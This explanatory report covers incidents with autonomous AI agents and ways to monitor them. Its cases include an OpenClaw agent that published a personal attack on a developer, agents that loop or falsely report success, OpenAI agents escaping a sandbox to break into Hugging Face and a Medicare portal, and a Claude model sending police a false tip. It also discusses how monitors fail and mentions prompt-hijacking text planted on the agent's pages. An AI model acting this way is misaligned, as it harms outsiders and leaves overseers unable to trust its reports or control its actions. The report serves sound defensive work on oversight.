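SOUL.md is the file that describes an OpenClaw agent's persona, and its default version includes an invitation for the agent to update it as it learns who it is. MJ Rathbun's version described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, to push back against anyone who tried to intimidate it, and not to stand down when it was right. The section headed "The Only Real Rule" prohibited being an asshole and leaking private information, and left everything else "fair game".

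Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. Getting a model to misbehave usually takes elaborate tricks to get around its safety training, and he found none here. Theahura, a blogger he quotes, called it "a very tame configuration". An operator who read the file in January might well have found it funny and seen no danger in it.

In a passage quoted on Hacker News, the operator said they did not know which model had added or changed some of the file's lines, including "Don't stand down". They assumed that some of the changes began after they connected the agent to Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post to each other. The file included an instruction to tell the user about any change, but nobody has produced a record of such a notice. The file's final wording is also slightly uncertain, because the copy the agent published in a farewell post lacks the last several lines of the operator's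 copy.

This gap makes the problem harder to fix. If the operator wrote the combative lines, they need to write better ones. If the agent picked them up from other agents, a rewritten file could change in the same way, so the operator needs to remove the agent's permission to edit the file or its access to the forum.

Keeping a history of the agent's instruction and memory files takes little work. Version control software such as Git stores each version of a file with the time of the change. A scheduled job outside the agent's control can save the files every night and send the operator any lines that changed since the day before. The agent must not have write access to the saved copies, or it could alter the history along with the files. Logging which model handled each run also helps, particularly if the operator switches between several.

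Operators who do not want the personality to change can make SOUL.md read-only, but the agent can still write "never back down" in its memory file and read it again the next morning.

### Who wrote the attack?

Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without its operator instructing, reviewing or approving it at 75%. In that case, he thinks the behaviour came from a combative personality file that the operator wrote, from the agent's own edits to the file, or, most probably, from some mix of the two. He puts the chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack at 20%, and the chance that a human was posing as an autonomous agent at 5%.

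Several details favour the first explanation. The agent worked through the night, and it researched and wrote two long posts faster than a person could by hand. The operator's statement has spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts have straight apostrophes and a style typical of AI text. The agent also apologised and did not repeat the attack, which would be odd behaviour for a troll.

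However, the operator is anonymous and may have invented both their account and the file. They could have sent the agent instructions at any point in the 59 hours. Somebody created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story becoming popular on Hacker News, although Shambaugh thinks strangers were probably responsible. To support the possibility that a person was posing as the agent, he cites an early Tsinghua University estimate that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook.

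In the statement, the operator wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond" between two denials. The context suggests a missing "not", and The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports the passage as a denial.

The activity record is good evidence that a program did the posting, but it cannot establish whether a person wanted the attack. In a comment below Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), Daniel Feenberg objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. He is right that autonomy can't be proven without it, and the operator has the full logs, if they still exist. Autonomy still seems the more likely explanation, but Shambaugh's 75% is one well-informed person's judgement, not a measurement.

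Shambaugh argues that it matters little whether the operator ordered the attack, because harassment is now easy and hard to trace in both cases. This is largely true for the person under attack, but the question matters more to other operators. A list of stop events or a history of the personality file helps someone who did not want their agent to attack anybody. If the operator ordered the attack, they chose to leave the agent running for six days, and no advice about monitoring would have made them stop it sooner.

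Whichever explanation is correct, a person controlled the account and could have removed the post. Shambaugh had no way to reach that person, and no outsider could check the story that person eventually told.

### What the victim could do

Shambaugh rejected the code, answered in the discussion and published his own account, but he knew of no one he could ask to switch the agent off. In his first post, which the AI Incident Database reprints, he points out that no central company controls OpenClaw agents and that nobody has to register to set one up. He had to appeal publicly to the unknown owner, and he asked readers who were unsure whether the agent was theirs to check.

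GitHub could probably have halted this agent by suspending its account. One Hacker News commenter claimed that GitHub could also have identified the operator if ordered to. But legal orders take time, and whether an operator is liable for an agent's statements is a separate legal question.

Commenters on Shambaugh's blog said other people had tried cruder methods, filling the agent's GitHub pages with text meant to hijack it and with a string of characters that makes Anthropic's Claude refuse to continue. The string could have stalled the agent only while it was running on Claude, and the operator used several models. It may also have hindered Shambaugh, as the commenters thought it was why Claude stopped when he asked it to research the case.

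Shambaugh was unusually well prepared because he already knew how OpenClaw agents worked, had removed his personal details from data brokers' lists, and could spend hours that day writing a reply. "The next thousand people won't be ready", he wrote. Nobody seems to know how many such cases there have been. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes another agent that published angry blog posts about volunteers who had blocked its work. In November, Matias (2026), who cited Shambaugh's post, was still asking whether anyone was collecting examples of harassment by agents.

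An operator can make it easier for outsiders to report problems by stating on each of the agent's public profiles that the account belongs to an AI agent and listing an address that reaches a human. The address has to bypass the agent. MJ Rathbun's operator had told it to answer comments itself, so complaints on its GitHub pages went to the agent that had caused the trouble. Messages to the address should also trigger an alert on the operator's phone. Some communities let a complaint stop the agent directly.

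It is hard to know whether an address would have shortened the six days, because the operator already knew about the negative feedback. But a request from the injured person to take down a specific post would have been harder to dismiss as a complaint about tone. After the operator came forward, Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down, and its account soon became inactive. The operator may have been planning the shutdown anyway, since the agent's farewell post was titled "My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out".

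### Agent identifiers and the privacy objection

Operators can leave out a voluntary address, and careless ones probably will. Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable and their owners traceable, with platforms required to enforce them. Before his case, researchers had begun to work out how this might be done.

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and co-authors examined agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Their *IDs for AI Systems*, from the same year, develops the first of these by proposing that each instance of an AI system carry an ID, which people dealing with that instance could use to look up information attached to it. One problem they set out to solve was the one Shambaugh faced, that people may not know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. They consider IDs most justified where a system can have large effects on the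 world, for instance by making payments or contacting people.

It is not obvious what an AI agent's ID should be attached to. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that AI systems can copy themselves, split and merge, and that a "single" agent is often a collection of instances running on several models. MJ Rathbun fits the description. An ID issued by a model provider would have changed or vanished whenever the operator switched models, so an agent like this one would have to have its ID attached to the GitHub account or the OpenClaw installation.

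People also need a reason to register. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach proposes a system modelled on company registration, which would offer limited liability and let courts enforce the system by removing that protection. This might appeal to a hobbyist who worries about a lawsuit, but it offers less to an operator who expects never to be found.

US Senator Mark Warner released a draft of the AI AGENT Act in June 2026. According to Paubox's *Senate bill would create FTC-vetted registry for AI agent providers*, the draft would require providers to link each agent to its human operator's identity. The national standards agency would also identify or develop ways to verify an agent's identity, registration status and actions (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The bill is mainly about agents that act for users of very large online platforms, and it is unclear how far it would apply to a person running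 free software on a rented server.

That person could also remove any identifier built into the software, so the sites where agents are active would have to do most of the enforcement. GitHub could require a working contact for every automated account, and a project could ignore code from agents without one. Operators who pass their agents off as human would escape this rule. MJ Rathbun's operator would have had to comply or lose access, because the agent openly presented itself as an AI.

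The main objection is privacy. Commenters on Hacker News expected the operator to receive death threats if their name came out, and one wrote that "a hundred thousand angry strangers with pitchforks" was not the accountability people were looking for. Shambaugh seems to share the concern. He found clues to the operator's location and demographic but kept them to himself because he did not want a witch hunt. A public register would expose everyone whose agent made an embarrassing mistake, and even a confidential register could leak.

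Other commenters replied that the operator had stayed anonymous for protection while their agent attacked Shambaugh by name. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* says he gave up a great deal of his privacy by coming forward. This is a good argument for making operators answerable, but a weaker one for publishing their names.

Outsiders can do most of what they need to without knowing an operator's name. A forwarding address is enough to ask for an agent to stop or for a post to come down. Operators can also prove anonymously that an agent is theirs. In his third post, Shambaugh asked whoever claimed MJ Rathbun to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Someone seeking compensation does need the operator's legal name, which a platform could keep confidential until a court ordered its release. The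 platform would still have to protect those names from theft, and some might be false. It therefore makes sense to ask for names only from operators whose agents publish, pay or contact strangers, while an agent that only sorts its owner's photographs needs no identifier at all.

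## Loops and silent failures: agents that ran on with nobody watching

MJ Rathbun's operator knew about the complaints and let the agent continue. An agent can also go wrong without its operator knowing. The program doesn't crash, no error appears, and the agent may report that everything is going well.

### Conversations and scripts that did not end

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes six OpenClaw agents that the researchers ran to see how they fail. Each agent had its own virtual machine, which ran around the clock. The agents used the chat service Discord and managed email, and they could run any command on their machines and edit their own instruction files. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave, often writing to agents they did not own. The study can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is.

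Its work on loops began with a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took down one of them, Flux. In fact, a person had been prompting the agents every few messages. The researchers then tried to produce a real loop in four ways.

First, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to watch its files until nothing had changed. Ash waited about three minutes and stopped. Next, the researcher asked it to write the time of its last check into a file and to monitor the same file, so every check would change it. Ash started two background scripts with no end condition and announced "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash said they would waste resources and create processes that would be hard to kill later. It left both scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

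In the third attempt, Flux mistook its own earlier messages in a shared channel for those of a second Flux, and began posting its source code publicly to compare the two. Ash described the mistake accurately but did not intervene. Flux ended the exchange after about six minutes.

The fourth attempt produced the long loop. The researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They did so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments AI companies use to measure and charge for text. They also designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, and Flux created a scheduled job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. The owner intervened after more than a week. Because this was an experiment, the owner may have known about the loop and let it run, so the nine days don't measure how long it took to detect.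 But neither the agents nor the software ended the conversation in that time.

Suzuki Shoten's *Part 3. OpenClaw Heartbeat Gone Wrong*, a small operator's account of using OpenClaw for client work, describes a much faster loop. Between 2:47 and 5:24 a.m. on March 29, 2026, with nobody watching, the agent made 19 tool calls. It read its files, checked the weather and edited its memory. The heartbeat checklist was empty, which the operator had taken to mean "do nothing", but another file included an instruction to look for work. Under instructions in a third file, the agent had to check the size of its session after every reply and archive a large one, and each check made the session larger. The night cost $1.29, about 43 times the expected daily cost.

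The loss was trivial, too small for the monthly spending cap that the author recommends to catch. Comparing each day's cost with the agent's normal daily cost would have caught it, but would probably have missed the conversation between Ash and Flux. Each heartbeat in the Suzuki account sent the model about 138,000 tokens of existing context, more than twice the total for the nine-day conversation, although the two accounts may count tokens differently.

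After changing the instructions, the Suzuki operator stopped the heartbeat and all scheduled jobs, left the server idle for over 30 minutes, and saw the total charge stay at $8.97. Any operator can test a shutdown this way. The figure should come from the model provider's billing page, which the agent cannot edit, though some of these pages update late.

### Reports of success that had not occurred

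Ash's "Setup Complete!" message was accurate because the scripts were running. In other cases, Shapira and colleagues found that agents reported results they had not achieved.

A researcher who did not own Ash emailed it a fictional password, asked it to keep the secret, and later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting mail. It eventually offered to reset the whole email account, and after the researcher approved this twice, it announced that the reset was complete. But it had erased only the mail setup on its own machine. Its owner checked the mail provider's website and found the email still there. Ash had lost its access to email, and the owner had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

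On another occasion, Ash told a researcher who had objected to being named in a public post that "the record is gone". It had removed the names from its memory files, but the current conversation still contained them. A second researcher noticed the contradiction because Ash had acknowledged in a private chat that it knew the person. Ash also said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then answered the next person who wrote.

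Agents can also fail to tell the owner something the owner needs to know. One researcher asked two agents to remember all their conversations, and each created a file that grew with every exchange. The researcher then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, until the mail server stopped working. The agents did not warn the owner that storage use was growing, and the owner was tracking it only because the researcher had asked for measurements.

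All of these cases could have happened without any intention to deceive, because the model writes its status report from whatever is in its context. If a command finishes without an error, the context shows a success, and the model is likely to report one. In the password case, the command worked but acted on the wrong copy of the mail.

An agent's own status report therefore does not show that its work is sound, because that depends on the state of a mailbox, a bank account or a stranger's phone, which the model may not have checked. A false report can also cause further errors. Shapira and colleagues point out that people and programs may base later decisions on it, and so may the agent if it saves the report in its memory file.

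Ash's owner discovered the truth by opening the mailbox. The operator of a personal agent can usually make a similar check in a minute. If the agent says it has cancelled a subscription, the operator can look at the subscription page, and if it says it has sent an invoice, the operator can look in the sent folder. Asking the agent whether it is sure isn't a substitute, because the answer is another report that the operator would have to check.

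### A status that outlived the model

Two posts by a pseudonymous blogger describe what happened when an operator looked at almost nothing but a status report. Both are anecdotes about one setup, and nobody appears to have checked them independently, but they include unusually detailed records.

Ashita Orbis' *The Container That Forgot to Stop* describes an OpenClaw agent that ran on a laptop in a container, an isolated software environment. A timer woke the agent every ten minutes for a "heartbeat". The agent's status file recorded 842 heartbeats, a stagnation level of zero and the assessment "PROGRESS CONTINUOUS", and its last entry was from March 5, 2026. Around that time, the subscription to the agent's model expired and every model call began to fail, but the timer kept waking the agent. When the operator opened the file on March 7, the container had been running without a working model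 for about two days, or perhaps 300 heartbeats.

The assessment may have been fair when the agent wrote it. It stayed in place because only the model could revise it, and the model had stopped working.

The operator still checked on the agent occasionally, glancing at the summaries it posted to Discord at each heartbeat. The summaries presumably ended when the subscription did, but people notice an alarming message far more easily than a missing one. A dead man's switch, which raises an alarm when an expected signal fails to arrive, would have covered this case.

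The status had been unreliable even while the model was working. The agent had designed its own stagnation check, which counted any forum reply as progress. For 25 heartbeats in a row, it posted replies from identical templates to the same three threads and then updated its notes, and the check recorded no stagnation. The interval between heartbeats had shrunk to one or two minutes, so this lasted roughly 25 to 50 minutes. The agent then described its behaviour as a runaway loop and turned to other work. During the experiment, it also posted the same thread title four times.

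The blogger's claim that nothing the agent did had consequences outside the container seems too generous. According to Ashita Orbis' *The Observation System*, the AI forum Moltbook suspended the same agent for duplicate content on February 11, after it posted 21 comments in 22 minutes. The agent's own record showed no stagnation in that period either. The forum's automatic moderation detected a problem that the agent's check was not designed to find.

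### Three signals

Chris Boyd's agent harmed people who had nothing to do with it. Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, had OpenClaw send him a news digest at 5:30 every morning. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) reports that after he gave the agent access to Apple's iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed random contacts. Boyd later patched the software himself. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, replied that the project was unfinished and meant for "tech savvy people" who understand the risks. Boyd's case suggests that technical skill is not enough protection.

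The report does not state how long the episode lasted or what ended it. Boyd could notice the problem himself because many of the messages came to him. If the agent had written only to his contacts, he would have depended on one of them to tell him. The gateway would have helped little, because it presumably recorded each message as a successful tool call.

An operator therefore needs separate signals for whether the process is running, whether the work is progressing, and whether the effects on other people are acceptable. A good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

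| Signal | Evidence from outside the agent | What the evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The process is alive | The operating system's list of running programs | A model that no longer answers, as in the container |
| The work is progressing | The finished result in the mailbox, folder or account | Repeated work, or work that nobody wanted |
| The effects on others are acceptable | Replies, complaints, suspensions and refunds | Harm to people who do not complain |

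The first signal is the easiest to automate and the least informative. Ash, Flux, Boyd's agent and the container would all have passed a check for it. A slightly better check tests whether the model can answer a simple question, which would have revealed the expired subscription within one check interval.

Progress is harder to measure because the operator has to decide in advance what counts as a result, but activity is a poor substitute. After shutting down the container, Ashita Orbis extracted three better measures from the agent's files: how similar its outputs were to each other, how many different targets it dealt with in a given period, and how much its claimed progress differed from its actual progress. A hobbyist can apply the first two to a folder of sent mail. Forty nearly identical emails to three people suggest a loop, even if all of them arrived.

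Site reliability engineers prefer alerts based on what users experience. The operator of a personal agent similarly depends on the people it affects for the third signal. Those people, like Shambaugh, may not know whom to contact, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the agent is working properly. An agent that writes only to its owner is therefore much easier to supervise than one that writes to strangers.

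Any of these signals can also be a false alarm, like the one that led Flux's owner to take it down. An agent named Flux took part in the later tests, so the owner evidently restored or rebuilt it. When the evidence is doubtful, an operator should stop the agent in a way that is easy to undo, such as shutting down the gateway while keeping its files.

### Counters that look for repetition

Nobody can watch these signals all night, so it makes sense to have software do it. The simplest tools work by counting. OpenClaw's *Bot loop protection* describes a limit that, by default, allows two bots to exchange 20 messages in 60 seconds and then suppresses the pair for a minute. This stops rapid exchanges, but slower ones can continue, according to the documentation.

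The conversation between Ash and Flux was slower. Even if each message had been a single token long, 60,000 tokens over nine days would average fewer than five messages a minute. The real messages were much longer, so the rate must have been far lower. A limit on the total number of messages would have ended the conversation regardless of its speed.

A second guard looks for repeated tool calls. In July 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection*, the guard's main detectors were off by default and normally judged each run separately, so they did not count repetition from one heartbeat to the next. The newer version of the document describes a simpler guard that is on by default. At the third identical call in a row, it adds a note telling the model to change its approach, and at the twentieth it blocks the call and ends the turn.

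This helps operators who never change the settings, but it catches only identical calls made in a row. The agent in the container updated its notes after each forum reply, so its replies were not consecutive. A message to a new recipient also counts as a different call, even if the text is the same, so the guard would not stop an agent that sent one unwanted message to each of 500 contacts.

### AIR: a check after every step

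Judging whether an action was harmful usually requires some understanding of what it did. *AIR* (Agent Incident Response; Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) uses the agent's own language model to make this judgment. Each of its rules has three parts: a trigger that names a tool, a check that describes in ordinary language what would count as an incident, and a remedy that lists what to do about it.

After each step, AIR selects the rules whose trigger matches the tool the agent has just used. The model reads each rule's check along with the current state of the environment, the latest result and part of the recent history, and decides whether an incident has occurred. If it has, the agent carries out the rule's remedy with its normal tools, and AIR ends the original task. Finally, the model writes a new rule to block future plans that would lead to the same kind of incident.

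In one example, a user asks an agent to tidy a project folder and report on the computer's configuration. The agent copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. Under the AIR rule, it deletes the copy and checks for others. The new rule then blocks plans to copy files from system directories into user folders.

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on three kinds of agent, all using OpenAI's GPT-5: one that wrote and ran code, one that handled objects in a simulated home, and one that used a web browser. The tasks came from existing collections of risky requests, and the researchers wrote the rules by hand from the risk categories in those collections. They counted only tasks in which the agent caused an incident, and people judged whether AIR had detected and repaired it. The totals below add up the results across categories.

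| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 (96%) | All 122 in the categories where repair was possible |
| Simulated home | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) |
| Web browser | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) |

The check and repair together took an average of 17 seconds for the code agent, 31 in the simulated home and 38 in the browser, which is far faster than a sleeping owner could respond. Harmless tasks took 40 to 44 percent longer in the two settings measured.

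AIR also reduced repeat incidents. The researchers ran a sample of 100 coding tasks three times, and incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to none as the agent accumulated rules. Results in the other two settings were similar. Because each round used the same sample, this shows that the rules prevent known incidents from recurring, but it is weaker evidence that they prevent new ones.

The researchers treated the harm as irreversible in 18 of the 25 coding categories, which contained 445 of the 567 incidents. In those cases, AIR can only make the same harm less likely to happen again.

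The evidence on false alarms is also limited. AIR raised no false alarms in 85 harmless tasks (50 in the home and 35 in the browser), but the agent failed to complete 27 of the browser tasks for other reasons. By the usual statistical rule, no false alarms in 85 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5 percent. At that rate, an agent that runs a task every half hour could have one or two tasks wrongly ended each day.

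Writing the remedy into a rule beforehand clearly helps. When the remedy was removed and the agent had to work one out, successful repairs fell from 92 to 81 percent in the home and from 98 to 77 percent in the browser. Rules written by GPT-5 detected between 85 and 96 percent of incidents, but some were too narrow, and others called for impossible remedies such as restoring a deleted file. An operator who has a model draft the rules should read them before relying on them.

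### What a check inside the loop cannot see

AIR runs inside the agent's own loop, so it depends on the same model whose mistakes it is supposed to catch. If the model misunderstands what a command did, it may misjudge the incident in the same way. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the agent report its confidence, so that uncertain cases can go to a person or a second check. That would help when the agent is unsure, but not with confident errors like Ash's report about the deleted email.

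AIR also runs its check only when the agent completes a step. The agent in the container took no steps after the subscription expired, so AIR would have had nothing to check and no model to check it with. A rule against processes with no end condition could have caught Ash's background scripts, but only when Ash started them, because after that they ran outside the agent's loop.

A monitoring model can also miss problems that build up slowly. Every message between Ash and Flux was harmless, so a model given only the recent history may flag nothing on the ninth day. The detection rates also come from rules written for hazards the researchers already knew about, whereas Boyd would have needed a rule against long conversations, a problem he presumably had not expected.

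Within these limits, checks like AIR's suit an agent that takes separate, reversible actions, such as moving files or drafting replies. They should not be the operator's only source of information, because the basic design repairs the damage and ends the task without notifying the owner. An operator who uses it should have a separate program send each incident record and new rule to their phone, since the new rules change what the agent will do next.

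A separate monitor doesn't depend on the agent's model, but it can fail in its own ways. In the second Ashita Orbis account, another AI model, Claude Opus, ran every three hours to review the agent's output. The process that copied this output to the monitor failed almost immediately because of a scheduling conflict. For 15 turns in a row, the monitor checked an empty folder and filed a correctly formatted report that there was nothing new, although the agent was active the whole time. The monitor also attributed the agent's failure to form relationships on Moltbook to its social abilities, until a repair uncovered 155 replies that had never reached it.

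The monitor's output was the same whether the agent was quiet or the connection was broken. An operator can tell which is the case by adding a harmless test item to the agent's output, such as a message with a known phrase, and checking whether the monitor reports it. Repeating the test every week or so would reveal a connection that has broken since the last test.

After 30 turns, the operator decided the monitor was not worth its cost and retired it, but left its scheduled job in place. The job ran 39 more times, at an estimated cost of $5.85 to $11.70, and the monitor kept recording that someone should stop it. If the three-hour schedule held, the runs continued for nearly five days. The monitor had no authority to stop itself, and the operator was not acting on its reports. Retiring an agent or a monitor therefore includes disabling its scheduled job and checking, after the next scheduled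 time, that it did not run.

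## Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic: delays in noticing and in telling those affected

OpenAI and Anthropic keep detailed logs and employ staff to watch for trouble. Even so, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another AI company's systems and an Australian government portal, and an Anthropic model sent the police a false tip about a murder. The dates of all three incidents are public, so the delays in noticing them and telling those affected are easier to measure than in most hobbyists' cases.

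In each incident, the company took time to notice what its agent had done, and then more time to tell the people affected. Either delay can be short while the other is long.

### Hugging Face: two warnings before the break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents got into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were taking a test of hacking ability, for which OpenAI had switched off some safeguards. OpenAI meant them to work in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet. They targeted Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold solutions to the test.

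The first warning came on June 27, two weeks before the break-in, when a monitoring tool alerted staff to unusual activity on OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to the hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had taken control of an internal server the day before the alert, and they kept using it until their traffic knocked it out late on July 4.

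That outage was the second warning. Responders found signs that someone had taken over the server, and on July 5 they took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They reported the flaw to the software's developer on July 6. The tests resumed on July 7, after OpenAI had blocked the routes it knew about. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the public internet by another route.

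The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face noticed it first and announced a security incident on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's own alert, at 12:03 UTC on July 19, concerned activity inside its network. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. That day, OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably involved, and it told the public on July 21.

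Moon (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, cites a Reuters report that the agent had been free for a week before OpenAI noticed. OpenAI's later timeline shows a longer delay. Agents got back onto the internet after the repairs on July 8, eleven and a half days before the July 19 alert. Hugging Face's data first leaked about eight days before the alert. Agents in earlier runs had reached the internet as far back as May.

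But staff who could have stopped the test had known since June 27 that agents were doing something unexpected, so part of the failure was in deciding what to do, as it was for MJ Rathbun's operator. Ending that run might not have prevented the break-in, which began after a rebuild and relied on a different flaw. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

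The shutdown was also slow. Responders began ending the tests 5 hours and 34 minutes after the July 19 alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. By July 23, OpenAI had reports that everything using that family of models was off, but it then found one more version running and shut it down on July 29.

OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of models' reasoning and actions, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

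OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made this estimate after it knew the details of the incident. On June 27, staff received an alert but let the run continue, so the 30-minute rule probably matters at least as much as the new monitoring.

### The Medicare portal: a month between knowing and telling

The Medicare incident began earlier, between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19, Australian time, when an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance. The agent had been assigned to research medical spending and had already tried and failed to get unpublished data from another Australian institute. It took both public and non-public data from the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)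 draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, released to parliament by the government, to reconstruct what happened next.

OpenAI noticed the incident first, but only in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Its security team had documented the incident by August 12, up to 54 days after it happened, when there was presumably nothing left to stop. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on September 10, at least 29 days after documenting the incident. It described what the agent had done, reported no evidence of access to patient records or personal information, and offered a briefing.

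The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff found it almost 36 hours later during a daily check on a Friday afternoon. They began validating the flaw on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email.

*Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports Anthony Albanese's complaint about OpenAI's delay. The complaint seems fair. OpenAI had to find one run among billions, which helps explain why the search took weeks, but it then waited another four weeks after it had a written record of a break-in at a known agency. It may have spent some of that time checking what the agent had reached, but it could have sent a first warning before it finished. In the meantime, Services Australia did not know about a flaw that someone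 else could have found and used.

OpenAI had been much faster in July, when it told both the software developer and Hugging Face within about a day. In those cases its responders were dealing with an emergency, and the other company could help them. The Medicare incident turned up in old records, when OpenAI had no practical need to tell anyone. A hobbyist who finds last month's mistake in a log has just as little practical reason to report it quickly.

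OpenAI's new incident plan will clarify who decides about notifying affected parties, though the description of that plan gives no deadline for doing so.

### The Philadelphia tip: one form, found 72 days later

At about 11:30 p.m. on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia's police collect tips about unsolved killings. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description.

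Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions "did not rule out form submissions", though they prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. Whoever wrote the instructions had evidently not considered that submitting a form could do harm because of what the model might write in it.

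Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that the company told the police on October 7, two days before it published its report. The police had not noticed anything. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then searched the site's records and found that the tip had been marked as spam and had never reached investigators.

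Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and several related cases as having had "minimal real-world impact". The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", and pointed out that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families". Both assessments can be right. The impact was small because the tip landed in spam, which Anthropic did not control. If a detective had read it, it could have wasted days of work.

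Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. The company is changing Claude's training to make this less likely, and has turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". Turning off access is the stronger measure for now, because a model that is offline cannot send a form to the police, even if monitoring misses the problem.

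A monitor that Anthropic had built for other purposes shows why incidents are hard to recognise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how it watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This improves on AIR, which checks each step only afterwards. But Haiku's task required web access, and filling in a form is not an escape, so the monitor would probably not have blocked the tip.

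### Which delay was longer

In the table, the Hugging Face incident begins with the first leak of that company's data. Starting from the June 27 warning instead would lengthen OpenAI's delay in responding but not its delay in giving notice.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | July 11 | June 19 | July 18 |
| The AI company detects it | July 19 | By August 12 | September 28 |
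| What ended it | Break-in over by July 13; OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 19 | Presumably the end of the run | Nothing to stop after the form was sent |
| The AI company tells those affected | July 20 | September 10 | October 7 |
| Time to detect | 8 days | Up to 54 days | 72 days |
| From detection to notice | 1 day | At least 29 days | 9 days |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Anthropic |

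In Philadelphia, detection took 72 of the 81 days before the police heard anything, so better monitoring would have helped most. In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew four weeks before the agency did, and even perfect monitoring would not have shortened that delay. Only a rule about whom to tell and by when could have done so, and some laws impose one.

Monitoring during a run is also more dependable than searching the records later. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic looked for similar cases in about 141,000 transcripts, the full records of hacking-test runs in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. It found three. In August, it discovered that the search had left out a set of transcripts, which included a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that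 followed. A first scan of roughly 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million, and Claude's review of those turned up no other cases as serious.

The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, in part because the first search did not include the right records. Anthropic had also been wrong about the tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet. Operators are unlikely to check whether an agent used something they believe it can't access, so they need to test that belief, for example by asking the agent to open a harmless web page that it should not be able to reach.

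### What carries over to one person with one agent

These incidents are poor evidence of how often a personal agent will do something similar. The laboratories run very many agents, sometimes on tests that call for hacking and with safeguards off. OpenAI says the guardrails in its public products would have identified the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. Someone who uses an agent to sort email has little reason to expect it to break into a company's systems.

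The Philadelphia case is closer to a hobbyist's situation, because it involved a model that anyone can pay to use, ordinary web pages and a list of prohibitions with a gap. A hobbyist's list will have gaps too, so it is safer to name the few sites where the agent may submit forms, and to enforce that list outside the model, than to try to anticipate every harmful form.

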